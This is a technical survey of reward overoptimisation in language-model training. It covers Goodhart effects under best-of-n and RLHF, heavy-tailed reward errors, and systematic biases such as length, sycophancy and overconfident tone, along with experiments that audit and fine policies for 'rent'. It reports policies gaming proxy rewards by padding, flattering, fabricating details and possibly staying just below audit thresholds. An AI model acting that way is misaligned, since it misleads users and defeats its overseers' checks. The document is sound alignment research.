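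Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, but that also gave it more data. Training on only the latest round's comparisons was a fairer test of the extremal account, because it kept the amount of data constant and changed only where the responses came from. It also prevented the collapse. Poor coverage of the optimised policy's outputs gives a reason to expect this result, but ordinary noise does not. However, a causal account predicts the same improvement, because if the optimised policy writes long answers that are no better, comparisons between those answers can train the reward model not to reward length alone.

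The prediction of steady gains from stage to stage held up less well. Among policies that carried on from the previous round, as in Gao and colleagues' derivation, those that started from the previous policy unchanged performed worst. They failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. The formula assumes short stages, and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result does suggest that developers need to retrain the reward model before the policy has gone far past its peak.

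### The winner's curse

When true quality declines because of best-of-n or a similar selection method rather than training, researchers call it inference-time reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions. If every bidder estimates the value of an oil field, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, drawing more responses makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one is overrated.

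The comparison explains why the highest-scoring output's true quality is lower than its score, but not why true quality would fall with further optimisation. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest-scoring output from a larger sample is still better on average than the one from a smaller sample. For true quality to decline, the highest-scoring outputs must be worse than those scoring just below them.

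Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this condition exactly. Rank all the possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The expected true quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top ranks. With 64 draws, nearly half of that weight lies in the top 1 per cent. A reward model can therefore rank responses well overall and still choose badly if Q falls near the top. If Q never falls, V(n) never falls either.

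Khalaf and colleagues show that as n increases, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove only that the curve turns at most once, so a decline isn't inevitable, even though they call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking". Even the limit of one turn depends on a condition, because in Gui and colleagues' version V(n) can turn up to as many times as Q does.

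Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging, which means using the proxy less aggressively. One form stops drawing responses when another draw would no longer raise true quality. Another, soft best-of-n, picks a response at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where a smaller λ gives the proxy score less influence. To choose the number of draws or λ well, developers need a sample of true scores, for example from a slower and better judge.

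The first test of hedging used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a deliberately flawed proxy. The proxy was correct except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5 per cent, hedging improved true quality by about a tenth over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. This is unsurprising, since 50 draws have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one response from the flawed region. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences. Where overoptimisation occurred, hedging again kept the policy's true quality near its peak. Some proxies were at odds with the gold reward from the start, and the best choice was to ignore them.

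### How general is the rise and fall?

The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy directly on preference comparisons without querying a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarisation with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's summaries beat those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and some runs with a loose KL limit peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

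Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that the causes may differ from those in ordinary reinforcement learning. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

True reward can decline under optimisation even when both it and the proxy are known exactly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran 30,400 tests with known true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids an agent has to cross. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the tests. They explain this geometrically: the achievable patterns of behaviour form a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves the policy straight towards higher proxy reward until it reaches a face. The policy must then move along the surface, where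 the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. This closely resembles Garrabrant's boundary example of extremal Goodhart, and it involves neither noise nor a reward model facing unfamiliar data. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies the researchers sampled.

More recent language models show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout (2026)* describes training on rubric rewards, which score answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points within 600 steps. The gold scores were measured on different benchmarks from the training questions, which may explain part of the gap between proxy and gold. *From Curiosity to Caution (2026)* reports that quality rose and then fell under ordinary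 best-of-n, and attributes this to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. With a more pessimistic selection rule, quality kept improving as the number of draws grew, which fits the extremal account.

Aouad and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to the original design, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They focused on how high the gold reward peaks. With up to 8,192 draws per prompt, the peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.

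They also prove a ceiling on the gain that depends on the amount of preference data. This ceiling implies that the useful KL divergence grows only with log M. Moving further can't raise the ceiling, but the proof doesn't imply that quality must then fall. They simulated KL-regularised reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a policy, so their results don't show how a trained policy would behave at the same KL divergence.

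Gui and colleagues found much less overoptimisation when they measured true quality by whether answers were correct. They tested 13 learned reward models on five public tasks, 65 combinations in all, with 32 responses per prompt. In only six combinations was the average quality of the top eighth of responses below the average of all responses, and all six involved writing code. Only one reward model showed a clear rise and fall in quality, with the peak at two draws. With three others, selection produced worse programs than picking at random, starting from the first comparison. The usual form of extremal Goodhart doesn't describe those three, because it requires an initial range in which the proxy works.

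In their theory, true quality can also level off without falling, depending on the tail of the error. The rarity of declines in the 65 combinations is harder to interpret, because 32 draws correspond to at most 2.5 nats, and in the invented best-of-n case above, the gold reward would still be rising at that point.

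## Is regressional Goodhart always mild?

In the bell-curve model, regressional Goodhart reduces the designers' gain but never eliminates it. This result depends on the bell curve, which isn't part of the definition of regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for error whatever the error's distribution, and with some distributions, stronger selection eventually eliminates the whole gain.

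### Independent error with heavier tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same model, U = V + X, with X independent of V. In one version, optimisation means keeping only the outputs whose score reaches a threshold t, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. Thomas and Kwa assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, so the model contains no change of regime, intervention or opponent.

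They prove that the outcome depends on the tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, the error has a lighter tail than any exponential. Expected V then rises without limit, provided that V itself has no upper limit. The opposite happens if X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, meaning that tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1. Expected V then returns to its average before any selection, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (This result needs a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions have it.)

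For an example with numbers, let V follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the expected true value of the outputs that pass each threshold:

| Error X | U ≥ 3 | U ≥ 10 | U ≥ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, variance 1 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

In the last row, an output of true value v passes a high threshold t with probability 1/(t − v)³, which is roughly (1 + 3v/t)/t³. Better outputs have a relative advantage of only about 3v/t, so expected V shrinks to about 3/t. At the lowest threshold, the power-law proxy still does better than the exponential one, so results there don't reveal the later decline.

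The reason is that the shape of the tails determines whether a high total is more likely to come from one extreme draw or two moderate ones. Suppose that for both V and X, the probability of reaching x falls like exp(−xᶜ). Then the probability of getting a total of t from a single extreme draw falls like exp(−tᶜ), and the probability of getting it from an equal split between V and X falls like exp(−2(t/2)ᶜ). The exponent for the split is 2¹⁻ᶜ times as large. With c = 2, as for a bell curve, it is half as large, so the split is more likely and the top scorers have both high V and high X. With c = ½, it is 1.4 times as large, and the top scorers owe almost everything to one extreme draw. The switch comes at c = 1, the exponential case. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme draw is nearly always an error. If V has the heavier tail, the extreme draw is nearly always V, and a high score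 becomes a good sign.

Regressional error can therefore make true quality rise and then fall, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed isn't by itself evidence of extremal Goodhart. But when the error is independent of V, selection can't push expected V below its starting value, because a better output needs less error in its favor to pass any given threshold.

Extremal Goodhart doesn't have to be severe either. In the change-of-regime formula, quality rises with the score again after the drop, so the designers lose little if the drop is small.

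"Catastrophic" is a strong word for catastrophic Goodhart, in which the optimised model is only as good as the model before optimisation. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a catastrophe must at least leave things worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. They add that this isn't enough, since a robot that knocks over a vase would qualify. They measure severity by how far the agent moves the world towards a state unrelated to human preferences. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore leads to a catastrophe in their sense only if deploying the original model would have done so too.

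### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, then for any score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that score within that limit. Developers who train with a KL penalty therefore can't rely on closeness to the starting policy to prevent serious harm in this case. The theorem doesn't require V and X to be independent.

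The policy in the proof behaves almost exactly like the original, but with probability c/t it produces an output that scores above t. This raises the average score by at least about c. Its KL divergence from the original is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the score U satisfies P(U > t) = 1/t³, and take t = 1 million. A policy that writes an output scoring above t once in 100,000 responses raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the score followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require at least 112 nats. Such a small KL divergence also leaves almost no room for the true goal, V, to improve. If V follows a bell curve, the bound from Aouad and colleagues limits its gain to about 0.02 standard deviations.

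The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case V might grow too. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme. A reward with an upper limit, such as pass or fail, rules out this failure. Clipping an unbounded reward does too, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit a loss once it passes the clipping threshold.

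### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 short outputs from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores for random text and the Starling scores for Llama's outputs both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random text had a heavier tail than a bell curve, but the evidence was ambiguous on whether the tail was heavier than exponential.

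Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method adapted from jailbreak research. The best sequence scored only a few points above Llama's average and was astronomically improbable. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would raise average reward by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, far less than ordinary selection gains for the same divergence.

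These 2024 results concern small models and provide little evidence about outputs rarer than about one in 16,000, which best-of-n starts to select at roughly 9 nats. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether its estimated parameters were stable. But newer measurements agree with theirs. According to *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), reward scores for a range of prompts and models often have a skewed body, but their upper tail closely matches a truncated bell curve.

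In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise accept that open reward models tend to look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what a heavy tail would do, they created one by raising the proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With a Rényi penalty, which penalizes outputs much more heavily when they have become far more likely than before, the gold reward rose and levelled off.

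Raising a score to a power doesn't change which of two outputs has the higher score. Best-of-n would therefore pick the same responses before and after the change, although KL-penalised training gave much worse results. A light tail in the raw score matters for what a KL penalty can prevent, but it can't show whether the top-ranked outputs are good.

Training can also produce a heavy tail that wasn't there at the start. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model received only the policy's token numbers, without the prompt, so nonsense could score well. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and an independent reward model's rating rose and then fell. The setup is artificial, since a normal training run would include the prompt and translate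 the tokens properly. But it shows that measuring the tail on the starting policy's outputs isn't enough to predict the tail after training.

### When the error depends on the true goal

If tails are mostly light, heavy-tailed independent error is a poor explanation for the declines seen in experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors aren't independent of true quality, although they don't rule out heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used. Independence is also hard to believe. For example, an expert may judge ordinary proposals well but badly overrate one written to manipulate the reader, and a manipulative proposal is likely to be worse than an honest one.

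A fall in true reward below its starting point is better evidence of dependence, since selection with independent error can't cause it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one to represent the true goal. The model's true reward fell from 16.37 before this training to 9.16 after training without any penalty. Training does more than reweight outputs by score, and instability could have caused some of the drop, but independent error alone is an unlikely cause.

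It might seem enough for the error to average zero at every level of true quality and to have a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample:

V ~ Normal(0, 1)
X ~ Normal(0, 4) if V is between −1 and 1, and X = 0 otherwise

The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs, and has an error with variance 4 for those in between. Kwa and colleagues state that expected V goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It does stay bounded, but the limit is 1, as three steps show:

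1. An output outside the middle range has U = V, so it passes the threshold t with a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). An output in the middle range with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, which has a probability of roughly exp(−(t − v)²/8). For large t, this is vastly more likely, so nearly all the outputs that pass come from the middle range.
2. Within that range, the share of passing outputs with true value v is proportional to exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(t − v)²/8), leaving out a factor that hardly varies with v. Dropping the part that doesn't contain v leaves exp(−5v²/8 + tv/4).
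3. As t grows, the term tv/4 dominates, and the passing outputs crowd towards the highest value of v in the range, which is 1.

Expected V does not approach this limit steadily. It is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, falls to 0.32 at a threshold of 4, and rises to 0.57 at 10 and 0.89 at 40. If every output had an independent error of variance 4, expected V would be 2.1 at a threshold of 10 and 8 at a threshold of 40. Making the proxy more accurate for the best outputs has therefore made strong selection much less useful, because those outputs lack the large positive errors that carry some ordinary outputs past a high threshold.

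Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for bounded true values. If the error is normally distributed with a spread that depends on the true value, extreme selection converges on the true value where the spread is widest. The spread matters more than the true value because its effect on the probability of an extreme score grows with the square of the score, while the true value's effect grows only in proportion to the score. In the counterexample, the spread is the same throughout the middle range, so the true value determines where in that range selection converges.

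If the spread is widest for bad outputs, selection can do worse than picking at random. This happened in some of Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 draws. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the same effect turns best-of-n into a contest between the luckiest right answer and the luckiest wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where both groups' scores follow bell curves. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy improves at first and eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly

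n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

draws, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With a gap of 1 between the means, this comes to about 3,000 draws if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but only about 7 if they differ by 0.5.

Dependence of this kind doesn't fit neatly into either category. The simplest regressional model assumes there is none, while extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency covers errors that are small on familiar outputs and large elsewhere. In the counterexample, the large errors occur among ordinary outputs. Someone who diagnosed the problem as extremal and therefore kept the policy close to familiar outputs would not prevent these errors.

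### Weak, strong and benign forms

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead classify Goodhart effects by how much damage they do, based on the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. They call the law weak if this correlation goes to zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful.

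With a true goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent exponential error, the expected goal rises to a plateau as selection gets stronger. With power-law error, it rises, drops sharply and returns to its starting value. By their rough estimate for this case, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 isn't safe for selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent. How soon the drop comes varies, however. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, quality was still rising at 512 draws when the error had only a slightly heavy tail, although their theory implies that it must eventually return to the average.

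Majka and El-Mhamdi define the forms by where the goal ends up:

- **Benign:** the goal still reaches its maximum, as in the bell-curve model.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

By these definitions, a return to the starting value counts as weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper counts the fall that leads to it as strong. Readers therefore need to know which definition is in use to interpret the label "strong".

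Both papers show that dependence between the error and the goal can do more damage than heavy tails alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking the proxy only for bias and variance would reveal no problem. But the error has a slightly heavier tail where the goal is worse, and as selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit.

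In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal can't be negative, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to zero. The expected goal among options scoring above m then falls roughly as (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 but 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail makes the outcome worse, whereas with independent error it makes the outcome better. Tail weight alone is therefore not a reliable way to judge severity when error and goal aren't independent.

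### A guarantee that allows for dependence

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires neither independence nor light tails. It assumes that the proxy and the true goal both have a finite variance and that their correlation over the starting policy's outputs is some positive number r. If ΔU and ΔV are the changes in their averages, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

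ΔV ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1 over the optimised policy's responses. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The policy that writes a freak output once in 100,000 responses makes such outputs 10 trillion times more likely than they were under π₀. This adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule the policy out.

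For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about n/2 for large n. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal and its scores follow a bell curve, the bound guarantees the following:

| Outputs drawn | Proxy gain ΔU | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | None |

Even with a good proxy, the guarantee stops holding somewhere between 16 and 32 draws. True quality may well keep rising after that, and it would if the error were independent and normally distributed. But correlation alone isn't enough to guarantee this, because it mostly reflects ordinary outputs, and strong selection uses very few of those. The bound therefore protects the designers mainly because staying within it keeps them from optimising very hard.

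In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty worked slightly better than the KL penalty. With the best setting for each, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting model. Both penalties prevented the collapse to 9.16. We would expect such a small difference between them if the reward model's tail is light, because the proof that KL penalties can fail depends on a heavy tail.

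## Are length, flattery and confident tone noise or systematic bias?

The simplest regressional model treats a reward model's error as random, so overrated answers have nothing in common except that the reward model overrates them. But a trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its error can count as random only if nothing recognisable about a response predicts it. If the model overrates long answers on average, that part of the error is systematic. With a bathroom scale, averaging repeated weighings reduces the error from a flickering display but doesn't correct a scale that always reads 2 kilograms heavy.

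### Length

With some early reward models, much of the reward gained through reinforcement learning came from longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets and grouped the responses by length into bands of 20 tokens (words or word fragments). Improvements in the writing itself should have raised the reward within each band. On WebGPT, a set of general-knowledge questions, 98 per cent of the gain came from longer responses instead. That figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training were of similar length, but it was still 85 per cent in a run with a stronger KL penalty. On technical questions, only about half the gain came from length.

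Training the reward model on the WebGPT comparisons turned a slight tendency to favour longer answers into a strong one. Human judges chose the longer answer in only 55.7 per cent of the comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt.

Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using short and long versions of the same correct solution. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, penalised long correct solutions so much that short wrong ones more often outscored them.

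Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias with a simple edit. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over long solutions, subtracted the average over short ones, and deleted the resulting direction from the activations. In the older model, this cut the correlation between score and length on a different benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Random error would not carry over from one dataset to another in this way. The edit raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent with 64 draws per mathematics question.

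### Flattery and agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sycophancy is the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistakes. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 draws. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually won, but they lost 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

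More recent evidence suggests that people's own preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three sets of human comparisons. In one set, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

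The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, human judges can prefer agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their preferences can still learn that agreement itself earns reward. A reward model can therefore overrate flattery even if the judges don't like it.

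This systematic error is harder to remove than length bias. Fein and colleagues selected questions that their reward models got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Deleting a single direction couldn't reduce this error without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### Confident tone and persuasion

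All five of those reward models tended to give a wrong answer a lower score when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) found large differences between reward models on a similar test, which paired sound answers on law, policy and compliance with versions of about the same length that left out the appropriate caveats. One reward model scored the sound answer higher in only 21 per cent of pairs, another in 40 per cent and the best in 77 per cent. Independent noise would pull these rates towards 50 per cent, but not well below it.

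The best-known evidence that training makes models more persuasive is weaker than it first looked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning, people accepted their wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18.3 points more often on a programming task, although the models were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

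In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never received the story that the questions were about. The policy received a version so short that it lacked the information needed for about 86 to 88 per cent of questions. When they reran one of the two reading setups with the full story and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened story, so the missing text wasn't the only cause. They didn't repeat the human study.

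We can still learn about error from the flawed setup. A reward model without access to the story can't check an answer, so it can only score how convincing the argument sounds. Training against it selects for convincing arguments whether or not they are right.

### Can noise make a policy more flattering?

A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the condition under which optimisation makes a behaviour more common. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For the policy that best trades off reward r against a KL penalty of strength 1/β, the frequency of the behaviour changes by

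Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. When β is small, this is roughly β × p(1 − p) × (the gap in average reward), where p is the initial frequency of the behaviour and the gap is between responses with and without it. Suppose 20 per cent of responses endorse a user's mistake and score 0.5 higher on average. With β = 0.5, the frequency rises by about 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.04, to 24 per cent.

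Now let the reward be U = V + X, with an error X that is independent of both the true goal and the behaviour. Then exp(βU) is the product of exp(βV) and exp(βX), and the average of exp(βX) appears as a factor above and below the line. It cancels, leaving

Cov(g, exp(βV)) / E[exp(βV)]

If the score contains independent noise X, training on it changes behaviour exactly as much as training on the true goal with the same β would, provided the average of exp(βX) is finite, which rules out heavy tails. The noise makes the score misleading, but it can't make a policy more long-winded or flattering than training on the true goal would. If training adds padding that the true goal doesn't reward, the error must be related to padding.

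### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in a controlled experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. In economics, rent is income that a firm obtains without producing anything of matching value. Here the firm is the policy, and its rent is the proxy score minus the gold reward, both measured in standard deviations. Rent is therefore the error X on a common scale, with the gold reward in place of the true goal.

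The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, whose scores correlated at 0.925. The policies and proxies came from two model families, Qwen and Llama, and had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The Qwen proxy was more accurate when given equal data. The team therefore trained it on fewer comparisons, so that both proxies identified the better response about 80 per cent of the time. They then trained each policy against each proxy for 600 steps, with three runs per combination.

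Gold reward rose at first and then levelled off while the proxy score kept climbing. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy score was rent. To find out which features produced the rent, Wang, Du and colleagues used eight rules that each removed one feature from a response, such as its formatting or closing summary, and left the other text unchanged. They rescored the edited responses and compared the loss of rent with the total rent added during training.

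They estimated the contribution of length differently, by comparing runs that produced longer and shorter answers to the same prompt. With the Qwen policy and the Llama proxy, for example, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens, an increase of about 1.4 on a natural-log scale. Each unit on that scale was associated with 0.15 more proxy score but only 0.05 more gold reward. Length therefore accounted for about 0.14 standard deviations of rent, or 30 per cent of the total rent added.

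They also tested the policies on 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and on 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain that is rent | Rent from length | Rent from formatting | Invented details | Factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | – | – | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | – | – | 95% | 21% |
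| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 22% | 35% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 14% | 8% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 30% | 4% or less | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 22% | 4% or less | 30% | 98% |

The shares for length and formatting overlap, and the length estimate is only correlational. But the two proxies, though equally accurate, produced very different policies. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost everything and made up answers when they lacked the information. Those trained against the Llama proxy usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

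Fabrication increased less than the 97 and 100 per cent figures suggest, because the starting policies already invented details most of the time. The Llama proxy changed behaviour more. Under it, the share of factual questions that the Llama policy answered correctly fell from 35 to 2 per cent.

These differences broadly follow the proxies' scores. On the starting policies' outputs, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty. The Llama proxy did not score the Qwen policy's inventions above such admissions. It scored the Llama policy's inventions 0.56 standard deviations above them, yet this policy also learned to invent much less. This is probably because sending the user elsewhere scored even higher, which a comparison of only inventions and admissions can't show.

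Sycophancy behaved differently. Endorsing a user's wrong suggestion lowered the gold reward by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations but hardly affected the proxy score. Such answers had high rent, but training did little to change how common they were. This is what the theorem predicts, because changing would barely have raised the policy's proxy score. The phrase "selecting for error" is therefore incomplete, because optimisation selects for a high proxy score and an error grows only if it raises that score. When the proxy fails to penalise a loss of true quality, the error can be large and systematic without growing.

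Formatting also increased in larger models that other developers had trained. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during training on preference comparisons, then stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

### Auditing the reward

If rent comes from recognisable habits, occasional checks by a better judge should teach a policy to avoid them. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy. They audited a random fraction of the training responses and replaced the proxy score of each with

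R = gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that only a tenth of the starting policy's responses exceeded. In the three main conditions, the probability of an audit multiplied by F was always 1. Two language models from a different family then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

| Training condition | Responses audited | F | Wins against starting policy | Proxy gain that is rent |
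|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |
| Length penalty | 0% | – | 60.4% | 60% |
| Lower of the two proxy scores | 0% | – | 61.4% | 22% |

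(A negative share means that the gold reward rose by more than the proxy score.)

With 5 per cent of responses audited, adding fines reduced the rent share from 37 to 21 per cent on prompts outside the training set. The policy must therefore have learned something general about which responses carry rent, which it couldn't have done if rent were unpredictable from one response to the next.

Frequent mild penalties worked better than rare severe ones. For the same expected penalty, auditing ten times as often raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.5). A simple economic model of deterrence would predict no difference. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the training method, because when a few responses in an update receive a very large penalty, they dominate that update.

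Targeted audits checked the responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They gave the best result apart from methods that used the gold reward, fully or partly, on every response, but they also checked more responses than the planned 5 per cent. They were no more efficient per audit than random audits. Under targeted audits, the excess of responses just below the audit threshold was 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. This could mean that the policy was learning to stay below the threshold, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

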